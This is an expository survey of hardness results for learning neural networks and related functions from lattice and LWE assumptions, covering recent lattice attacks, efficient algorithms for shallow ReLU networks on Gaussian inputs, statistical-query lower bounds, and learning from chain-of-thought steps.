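| Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024 | ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Standard Gaussian | Gaussian noise of size 1/n^c | Worst-case lattice problems have no polynomial-time quantum algorithm |
| Tiegel, 2024 | Intersections of ω(log log N) halfspaces | Real vectors, worst-case distribution | Exact | Worst-case lattice problems take exponential time, even on quantum computers |
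| Vardi, 2026 | Functions of ω(log log N · log log log N) variables | Bit strings, worst-case distribution | Exact | LWE takes exponential time |

Neither theorem about ReLU networks covers one hidden layer with Gaussian inputs and exact labels.

### Functions of very few variables

A κ-junta on N variables is a function that depends on at most κ of them, and the learner does not know which. Trying every set of κ variables takes time N^(O(κ)). A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, choosing each next bit based on the previous answers, until it reaches a labeled leaf. Every κ-junta is a decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves, so if juntas are hard to learn, so are trees of this size. The best known algorithm for trees with s leaves, by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, takes time N^(O(log s)).

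In November 2026, Vardi proved that both classes are hard to learn under either of two assumptions about LWE in dimension n. The stronger assumption is that no algorithm distinguishes LWE equations from random ones in time 2^(o(n)). The weaker one is that, for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1, no algorithm does so in time 2^(O(n^β)). In both cases, the algorithm receives only on the order of n·log n equations and needs an advantage above 1/10.

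| | No algorithm in time 2^(o(n)) | No algorithm in time 2^(O(n^β)) |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time learner for κ-juntas if κ is | ω(log log N · log log log N) | Ω((log N)^(1/β−1) · (log log N)²) |
| Running times excluded for κ = log N | N^(o(log N/(log log N)²)) | 2^(O((log N/log log N)^(2β))) |
| Best known algorithm for κ = log N | N^(O(log N)) | N^(O(log N)) |

Under the stronger assumption, the exponent in the lower bound is within a factor of (log log N)² of the exponent in the known algorithm's running time. For general κ, the factor is log κ·log log N. The last row also applies to decision trees with N leaves. The second column shows that β must exceed 1/2 for the excluded running times to include all polynomials in N.

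Ignoring constants, the threshold in the first column is about 33 variables when N = 2^1,000, compared with log N = 1,000. Under the weaker assumption, N must be much larger before the threshold falls below log N. With β = 2/3, the threshold is √(log N)·(log log N)², and N must exceed 2^65,536.

### How decryption comes to depend on so few bits

Like Klivans and Sherstov, Vardi starts from Regev's encryption scheme. Decryption normally involves every number in the ciphertext. To reduce how many numbers it involves, Vardi replaces the ciphertext with tables of results that Alice might need.

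In the small example, Bob sent the vector (7, 6). One table lists the multiples 0·7, 1·7, …, 12·7 modulo 13, and another lists the same multiples of 6. Alice's secret is (4, 7), so she looks up 4·7 = 2 in the first table and 7·6 = 3 in the second, and adds them to get the inner product 5. Anyone can compute the tables without the secret, which only determines which entries Alice reads. She reads the same positions for every ciphertext. With a single table containing an entry for each of the 169 possible secrets, she would read one entry instead of two.

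In general, the proof divides the n secret numbers into blocks of length t, and each block needs a table with q^t entries. For n = 1,000 and q = 1,000,000, blocks of length 1 give 1,000 tables with a million entries each, and blocks of length 2 give 500 tables with a trillion entries each. As the blocks get longer, the function depends on fewer entries, but the number of inputs grows very quickly.

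Rounding the entries saves more bits. Decryption works as long as the result is within about q/4 of the correct value, and the total encryption noise is always below q/8 for large n, which leaves room for small rounding errors in the entries. With 1,000 tables, each entry needs only 13 bits instead of 20. If Alice reads J entries, each needs only about log J bits, so decryption depends on about J·log J bits in total.

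The thresholds follow from the size of the tables. With inputs of length N, J can be about n·log n/log N. If N = 2^(cn) for a small constant c, J is proportional to log n, or roughly log log N, and the target depends on about log log N·log log log N bits. A polynomial-time learner would then run in time 2^(O(cn)). The stronger assumption rules out such a learner once κ grows faster than log log N·log log log N, because c can then shrink towards 0. Under the weaker assumption, N can only be about 2^(n^β), so the tables are smaller and Alice has to read more entries.

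A learner for these juntas can be used to distinguish LWE equations from random ones. The distinguisher treats the equations it receives as a public key, trains the learner on encrypted random bits, and tests the resulting rule on a new ciphertext. The rule is usually right if the equations come from LWE. If they are random, it is right only about half the time, because the ciphertext contains almost no information about the bit. For n = 1,000, there are 22,020 equations, and Bob can choose from at least 2^2,000 times as many subsets as there are possible ciphertexts, so nearly every ciphertext is about equally likely for both bits.

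This argument does not depend on computing time, so the distinguisher can produce exponentially many training examples from the same 22,020 equations. The proof requires this because N is nearly exponential in n.

### Narrow DNF formulas and sparse halfspaces

A κ-junta can also be written as a DNF formula with at most 2^κ terms of at most κ variables each. If κ is at most log N, the formula has at most N terms. According to Vardi, the resulting hardness proof is the first from LWE or worst-case lattice problems to show that polynomial-size DNF formulas are hard to learn. The formulas that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used had fewer terms, but each contained many variables. For terms of at most κ variables, Valiant's 1984 algorithm takes time N^(O(κ)), so the gap in the exponent is again a factor of log κ·log log N.

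Intersections of at most 2^κ halfspaces are hard at the same thresholds, even if every halfspace has 0/1 weights and a threshold of 1, and all the halfspaces together use only κ variables. This hardness therefore holds for networks with a hidden layer of N^(o(1)) neurons, each connected to only κ inputs.

Vardi's theorem assumes the hardness of a much better-studied problem than Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson's earlier result for juntas of O(log N) variables does, and it needs fewer variables. It leaves open whether O(log log N) variables are enough, and whether juntas are hard on uniformly random inputs. The tables in the proof are far from uniform, since all their entries come from a single short ciphertext.

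### Recent attacks on lattice problems

The best algorithms for worst-case lattice problems have improved several times in 2026, but they still take exponential time. Hhan gives an algorithm, suggested by ChatGPT, that finds a shortest vector in time 2^(n/2+o(n)), whereas the best proven bound from 2015 was 2^n. Approximating the shortest vector to within a factor of n^c takes time 2^(n/(2c+2)+o(n)), or about 2^(n/7) for a factor of n^2.5. Heuristic methods solve the exact problem faster, in time about 2^(0.29n), and the best quantum heuristic takes about 2^(0.26n).

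On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography produced by an internal research version of Claude. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The proofs come with Lean versions.

The attack applies to structured lattices. In the simplest kind, one random row determines the whole LWE matrix. For example, the row (1, 2, 3, 4) is followed by (−4, 1, 2, 3), (−3, −4, 1, 2) and (−2, −3, −4, 1). This structure makes keys shorter and encryption faster. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on module lattices, which combine a few blocks of this kind. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that practical attacks had so far ignored the structure.

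For a fixed number of blocks of size n, the new attack takes time n^(O(log n)), which is only slightly more than polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers that saw the papers before their release, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. The smallest versions use blocks of size 256, and stronger versions add more blocks instead of enlarging them, so the standards do not scale in the way that favours the attack. The panel nevertheless expects improvements to the attack.

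Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on structured or unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured systems. The learning results all use unstructured problems. Vardi's LWE matrix is uniformly random, and the Gaussian results start from arbitrary lattices. If someone extended the quantum attack to unstructured lattices, LWE could still be hard for classical computers, but the argument from worst-case lattices would no longer support the assumption that solving LWE takes exponential time.

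Some dependence on quantum hardness is difficult to remove. In 2013 Brakerski and colleagues found a version of Regev's reduction that needs no quantum computer, but it derives the hardness of LWE in dimension n from lattices of dimension about √n. It can therefore rule out algorithms running in time 2^(o(√n)), which falls just short of both of Vardi's assumptions.

### Algorithms that run in time 2^(o(n))

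Some versions of LWE can be solved in time 2^(o(n)), so the stronger assumption depends on the size of the errors. Lin and Vasudevan prove that time 2^((1/2+o(1))·n/ln ln q) is enough if the errors are smaller than any fixed power of n and the secret's entries meet a stricter bound. If the secret is arbitrary, the errors must meet that stricter bound. Errors of width √n are too large for the theorem. The algorithm repeatedly adds equations whose vectors nearly cancel, which leaves mostly accumulated errors on the right-hand side. If these are small enough, averaging over many such combinations reveals that the data are not random.

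*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) gives similar algorithms for scaled-up versions of seven encryption and signature schemes. One of these, FrodoKEM, uses unstructured lattices, so such attacks do not require structured ones. But FrodoKEM's secrets and errors are again small, bounded by a power of log n. The results do not weaken the schemes at their actual sizes.

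The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not by itself give a faster algorithm for LWE. The obvious way to write the product of a random n-by-n matrix and a secret vector as a formula uses at least n² variables. On such a formula, the new 3-SAT algorithms are slower than trying all q^n secrets, because they save so little in the exponent.

A structured matrix has a much shorter description, and the new algorithms can help in that case. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), written largely by ChatGPT, applies the method behind the refutation to structured LWE with secrets of 0s and 1s. If the errors come from an interval of W integers, the attack takes subexponential time when log W grows more slowly than √(log n). Errors of width √n are too wide for this, since log W is then about half of log n. Smart also describes extensions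 to other secrets and to unstructured LWE. To contradict Vardi's stronger assumption, such an extension would have to run in time 2^(o(n)) with uniformly random secrets and errors of width √n.

Vardi's weaker assumption could hold even then. The algorithms of Lin and Vasudevan take time 2^(n/ln ln n), up to constants in the exponent, and those that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis take 2^(n^(1−o(1))). Both are slower than 2^(n^β) for every fixed β below 1. Even if an attack this slow worked against errors of width √n, polynomial-time learning of decision trees with N^(o(1)) leaves would still contradict the weaker assumption.

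## What the results say about networks that train well

Engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights, although in theory even a network with one narrow hidden layer is hard to learn. In *On the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz (2014) called this the theory-practice gap and listed three ways around it: change the problem, add assumptions, or depart from worst-case analysis.

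Hardness theorems are compatible with networks that train well, because they state that every efficient learner fails on some target network and some input distribution. A network that learns to recognize photographs shows only that one learner succeeds on one target and one distribution. The theorems do have practical consequences. If RSA is secure, no feasible amount of training will teach a network of any size to decrypt messages from examples of ciphertexts and their contents.

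Whether the theorems matter for more ordinary tasks depends on their premises. In most of the theorems, an adversary can choose the inputs and the weights, the network can grow with the input length, and the learner sees only final labels. Dropping one of these premises can make learning easy, but doesn't always.

### A fixed number of neurons

The theorems on threshold and ReLU networks with correct labels rule out all polynomial-time learners only if the number of hidden neurons grows. If the number is fixed but the inputs are still arbitrary, the best known algorithms are nevertheless slow. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm that learns even an intersection of two halfspaces in time 2^(o(n)). It learns any function of k halfspaces, and therefore any threshold network with k neurons in its first hidden layer, in time

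2^(√n·(log n)^(O(k))).

Two halfspaces are hard to learn because a negative example violates at least one of them, but the learner cannot tell which. Alman and colleagues pick a random direction and keep only the examples that lie far out in that direction. About once in 2^√n attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, the direction aligns with the first halfspace's weight vector well enough that this halfspace classifies almost all the remaining examples the same way. If it accepts them, their labels depend only on the second halfspace, which linear programming can find. If it rejects them, almost all their labels are negative. Either way, the learner does slightly better than guessing, and boosting turns that slight advantage into high accuracy.

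For n = 10,000, √n is 100, so this is much smaller than 2^n, but it is still far from polynomial. No theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for two halfspaces either.

### A few neurons on Gaussian inputs

Much faster algorithms exist if the number of neurons is fixed and the inputs are Gaussian. They learn functions of the form

f(x) = λ₁·max(0, u₁·x) + … + λ_k·max(0, u_k·x),

where x has d coordinates, each u is an unknown vector of length 1, and each λ is an unknown positive or negative number. In 2023 Sitan Chen and colleagues found the first algorithm that takes polynomial time for every fixed k, but its exponent grew faster than any fixed power of k. Chen and Narayanan (2023), in *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks*, reduced the time to (dk/ε)^(O(k²)), where ε is the permitted root-mean-square error. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning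 One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, reduced it further to (dk/ε)^(O(k)). Neither result restricts the directions of the weight vectors.

Both results do limit the sum of the absolute values of the λ's. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with the function

max(0, u·x) + max(0, v·x) − max(0, (u + v)·x),

which is 0 unless u·x and v·x have opposite signs. If u and v are almost equal, this happens so rarely that a learner may see nothing but zeros. It then cannot estimate the function to within 1% of its typical size, however long it computes.

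The algorithms find the weight vectors by averaging over the data. For two different coordinates a and b, the average of f(x)·x_a·x_b is about 0.4 times the sum of λ_i·u_ia·u_ib over all neurons. Such averages form a matrix whose columns lie in the space spanned by the weight vectors. Once the learner knows this space, it can search k dimensions instead of d.

Positive and negative λ's can cancel, however. Eight ReLU neurons can compute

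|x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2,

and on Gaussian inputs this function has no correlation with any polynomial of degree below 4. The matrix is then 0, and the learner needs averages involving products of four coordinates. With more neurons, the cancellation can go further. If m is even, 2m neurons can cancel every average of degree below m. For 20 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the first useful averages have degree 10, and there are about 3 × 10^23 of them. This is why k appears in the exponent.

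If all the λ's are positive, no terms cancel. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this case whose running time is polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together, so it remains efficient even when the number of neurons grows polynomially with the input dimension.

| Signs of the λ's | Year | Running time |
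|---|---|---|
| Any | 2023 | (dk/ε)^(O(k²)) |
| Any | 2023 | (dk/ε)^(O(k)) |
| All positive | 2020 | (d/ε)^(O(1)) + (k/ε)^(O(k²)) |
| All positive | 2020 | (dk/ε)^(O(1)) + (k/ε)^(O(log² k)) |
| All positive | 2025 | (dk)^(O(1)) · 2^((1/ε)^(O(1))) |
| All positive | 2026 | (dk/ε)^(O(1)) |

The 2026 algorithm combines averages of high degree with a random probe vector r to estimate the matrix

λ₁·(u₁·r)^(2p)·u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λ_k·(u_k·r)^(2p)·u_ku_kᵀ.

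The high power makes one direction stand out. If the λ's are equal, p = 5 and r is twice as well aligned with u₁ as with any other weight vector, the first term is at least 1,024 times as large as each of the others, so u₁ dominates the matrix. The algorithm tries many probes to get a list of rough candidates, which it repeatedly refines, tests and prunes to at most k. It never writes out the full table of high-degree averages. The final rule is a linear function plus at most k absolute values, so it is a network with about twice as many neurons as the target.

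Allowing negative λ's again may make the problem much harder. If worst-case lattice problems are hard, then networks with one hidden layer, λ's of both signs, biases and slightly noisy labels are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, it remains open whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for networks with λ's of both signs but no biases or noise.

### Lower bounds that need no assumption

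Unconditional evidence suggests that the exponent in Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm cannot be much smaller, but this evidence covers only correlational statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a bounded function q of the input and receives the average of q(x)·y, up to a small error, rather than individual labels. Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis proved in 2020 that any algorithm of this kind needs about d^(Ω(k)) resources to learn k ReLU neurons with both positive and negative signs. The proof embeds functions like the eight-neuron example in a random plane.

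The family includes a standard way of training networks, gradient descent on the squared error. For a network h, this method changes each weight according to the average of (h(x) − y) times the derivative of h(x) with respect to that weight. The part with h(x) depends only on the inputs, so the labels affect the update only through the correlation between y and the derivative. As Chen and Narayanan point out, the lower bound therefore applies to noisy gradient descent on the squared error. It does not automatically apply to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after reading one or a few examples.

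Parity functions show how these lower bounds work and what they miss. Suppose the inputs are 100 uniformly random bits and the label is the parity of an unknown subset of them, written as 1 or −1. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so for any query q with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^100 parities add up to at most 1. At most a million parities can have a correlation with q above 0.001 in absolute value. If answers may be off by 0.001, 0 is an acceptable answer for all the others, so each query answered with 0 eliminates at most a million of about 10^30 candidates. After 10^23 such queries, more than 90% of the candidates remain.

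Queries about both the input and the label do not help here. Because the label has only two values, the average of any such query is a correlation plus a quantity that depends only on the inputs.

Yet Gaussian elimination learns parities easily, finding the subset from 110 random examples with probability above 99.9%. It succeeds because it combines individual examples exactly, which no statistical-query algorithm can do. Lattice reduction similarly learns a noiseless cosine neuron that statistical-query algorithms cannot.

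Noisy parities, however, remain hard for every known algorithm, so statistical-query bounds are a better guide to noisy problems than to noise-free ones. They also complement the conditional theorems, which cover every efficient algorithm but could stop implying hardness if someone finds an efficient algorithm for the problem they assume is hard. Both kinds of evidence exist for networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs, even when the labels are noise-free.

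### Small weights and squared activations

The theorems also let the weights be large or carefully chosen. Learning stays hard with random weights if the inputs can depend on them, and depth-3 networks on Gaussian inputs stay hard to learn when a little noise is added to the weights. Strictly limiting the size of the weights can make learning efficient. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) gives an efficient algorithm for learning depth-2 networks of sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The algorithm works on every input distribution, provided that the absolute values of each neuron's weights and bias add up to at most a constant L and the target's output stays at least 1 away from the decision boundary.

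The reason is that a polynomial of low degree closely approximates a sigmoid neuron with small weights, and hence the whole network. The learner lists all products of a limited number of inputs and finds a linear rule over them. But even for L = 3, the bound on the running time involves about the 55th power of the number of inputs. In the hard networks built from K-SAT formulas, each hidden neuron adds up n inputs with weight 1, so L grows with n.

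Livni and colleagues also replaced the activation function with the square, z². A network of constant depth then computes a polynomial of constant degree, which a linear method can learn on any distribution. With 100 inputs and one hidden layer, that polynomial has 5,151 coefficients. The whole class becomes learnable because it no longer contains the hard targets. When depth grows like log d, networks with squared activations can approximate other networks well enough that learning becomes hard again.

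In one experiment, Livni and colleagues trained networks of 40 hidden neurons to detect pedestrians in image patches, using 100,000 examples. Their greedy algorithm, which has a guarantee for squared activations, had a slightly lower test error than stochastic gradient descent and ran much faster. On this task, networks with squared neurons also did slightly better than networks with ReLU neurons, which are the harder class to learn.

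### Networks larger than the target

Practitioners often train networks with far more neurons than the task seems to need. Livni and colleagues tested the effect of this using random examples of 150 numbers each, labelled by a random network with 60 hidden ReLU neurons. They trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden neurons on these examples, and stochastic gradient descent converged much faster on the larger networks.

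Fitting is easy when a network has as many hidden neurons as there are examples, because random hidden weights will typically make the hidden layer's outputs on the examples linearly independent. The learner can then leave the hidden weights alone and solve a system of linear equations for the output weights. This method would fit random labels just as well, so Livni and colleagues expect such networks to overfit. They take the ease of fitting at this size as a sign that fitting becomes gradually easier as the network grows.

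Extra neurons can remove hardness that comes from restricting the learner's output. For example, Blum and Rivest's training problem is no longer hard with one more hidden neuron. Extra neurons cannot remove hardness for improper learners, because the learner in those theorems can already output a network of any polynomial size. The experiment is consistent with this because its inputs and weights were not adversarial. It shows that oversized networks can help on random data, where no one has proved that learning a single ReLU layer with exact labels is hard.

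### Showing the intermediate steps

All the theorems so far concern learners that see only an input and its final label. Parities become much easier to learn if each example also lists the running parity after every position. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parities might be 1, 1, 1, 0. The parity changes at positions 1 and 4, so both belong to the hidden subset. It does not change at position 3, although the bit there is 1, so position 3 is not in the subset. Twenty random examples almost certainly reveal a subset of 100 variables, and statistical queries are now enough to find it.

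*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in models that generate their output one token at a time, as language models do. A fixed function f reads the input and produces a token, which is appended to the input. The function then reads the longer string and produces the next token. After T steps, the last token is the answer, and the tokens generated before it are the chain of thought.

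Their simplest example uses a halfspace that reads the last d bits. Suppose that d = 3 and the halfspace outputs 1 if at most one of the last three bits is 1. Starting from 110, it produces 0, 1, 1, 0:

| Step | Last three bits | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 001 | 1 |
| 4 | 011 | 0 |

A learner that gets all four steps has four ordinary examples of a halfspace, each a linear inequality in the unknown weights. If it gets only the input 110 and the final answer 0, the three bits fed to the halfspace at the last step are unknown, because they depend on the weights it has to find.

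Joshi and colleagues proved two contrasting theorems about this class:

- Given the full chain of thought, an algorithm learns to predict the final answer in time polynomial in d, T, the input length and 1/ε.
- Given only final answers, no polynomial-time algorithm does noticeably better than guessing, whatever form its rule takes, if threshold circuits of some constant depth and polynomial size are hard to learn.

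The assumption in the second theorem holds if breaking RSA, solving certain lattice problems or refuting random K-SAT formulas is hard, or if suitable local pseudorandom generators exist. The first theorem extends beyond halfspaces to any class of next-token functions that has a reasonable Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension and that an efficient algorithm can fit to examples. For such a class, the whole multi-step computation is learnable from full chains.

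A lack of data does not explain the difference. There are at most 2^(O(d²)) different halfspaces on d bits, regardless of the number of steps. For d = 100, the usual counting bound shows that about 720,000 examples are enough for 99% accuracy and confidence, with or without the intermediate steps. For some other classes, seeing the intermediate steps does reduce the number of examples needed. A class of dimension D run for T steps can require on the order of D·T examples when only the answers are visible, but about D·log T are enough when the intermediate steps are visible too.

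The proof of the second theorem uses a single halfspace to simulate a threshold circuit, one step at a time. In the original construction, the size of the halfspace grew exponentially with the circuit's depth, so the proof worked only for circuits of constant depth. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) shows that a halfspace with O(ns + s²) weights can simulate a circuit of any depth with s gates and n inputs in O(s²) steps.

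The difficulty is that the same weights apply at every step. The weight connecting two gates depends on how many steps lie between them, so connections that span the same number of steps must share a weight. If four gates produce their outputs at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, the six gaps between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, all different, so every connection can have its own weight. Sets with this property are called Sidon sets, and mathematicians have long known how to construct large ones.

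Since the neuron can imitate circuits of any depth, learning from final answers alone is hard if one-way functions exist, which is a much weaker assumption than before. But the neuron is easy to learn from complete chains, even when it computes a pseudorandom function, because the chains contain enough information to predict the function without its key.

Magen and colleagues also tried this on images. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and recorded the outputs of its neurons. A single ReLU neuron trained on these outputs, without access to the network's weights, matched the network's predictions on about 99% of test images.

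### When the steps come from several sources

Language models learn partly from text that contains worked solutions, so the premise that learners see only final labels does not always hold for them. But these solutions come from many authors with different methods. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) showed that this variety can make learning hard again, even if every step is correct.

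In the first model, two sources always give the same final answer but may reach it by different steps. Each training example shows the steps from only one source and identifies that source, so the learner can easily fit a separate predictor to each source's examples. But each predictor is reliable only on the kind of input for which its source supplied the steps, and new inputs don't identify a source. If the rule that assigns inputs to sources is hard to learn, the learner may be unable to tell which predictor to use.

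Joshi and colleagues proved, under either of two assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of repeated halfspaces. If suitable local pseudorandom generators exist, this holds even when the number of steps grows arbitrarily slowly with d. If no quantum algorithm solves worst-case lattice problems in subexponential time, it holds when the number of steps may grow faster than log d · log log d. The learner can still offer two predictors' answers, at least one of which will usually be right.

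This resembles how people build some real training sets. MathInstruct, a collection of math problems with solutions, combines 13 subsets, some with explanations in words and others with executable programs. Similar questions can come from subsets with different styles. The resemblance makes the model relevant, but it does not show that the rule assigning questions to subsets is cryptographically hard to learn.

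Careful data collection can avoid the problem. In a second model, the learner receives an unsorted mixture of solutions from different sources. Learning can remain hard even when this mixture is polynomially large, but a small set filtered to a single source can be enough to learn efficiently. An efficient algorithm also exists if the learner can choose which source to ask for steps as it goes, and the number of requests to each source does not depend on the target error.

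### What a theory of training has to assume

The hardness theorems can be used to test explanations of why training works, because an explanation that applies equally to a hard case is incomplete. Random-looking weights are not enough, because learning stays hard on some inputs that depend on them. A larger network is not enough either, since improper learners can already use one. Gaussian inputs are enough for some networks with one hidden layer but not for networks with two, and intermediate steps may not help if they come from mixed sources. A proof that training succeeds must therefore combine assumptions or use a new one that the hard cases violate.

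We can learn much less from the theorems about which assumptions natural data satisfy. Their hard inputs encode clauses, hyperedges or tables computed from ciphertexts, and there is no evidence that photographs or ordinary text contain comparable problems. Gaussian inputs are simpler but do not resemble photographs either, so the efficient algorithms for them do not explain why image recognition works. The realizable setting also requires that a small network generate the labels, and nobody knows whether this is true of real data. Livni and colleagues similarly considered the assumptions behind an earlier positive result, for networks with random connections, unlikely to hold in practice.

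Joshi and colleagues take the success of training as a premise. They accept that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are hard to learn in the worst case, but note that predicting the next token from rich, consistent chains is believed to be easy in practice. They therefore assume an efficient method for fitting steps from any single source and ask what else can go wrong. Their hardness theorem for two sources holds even for a class that provably has such a method.
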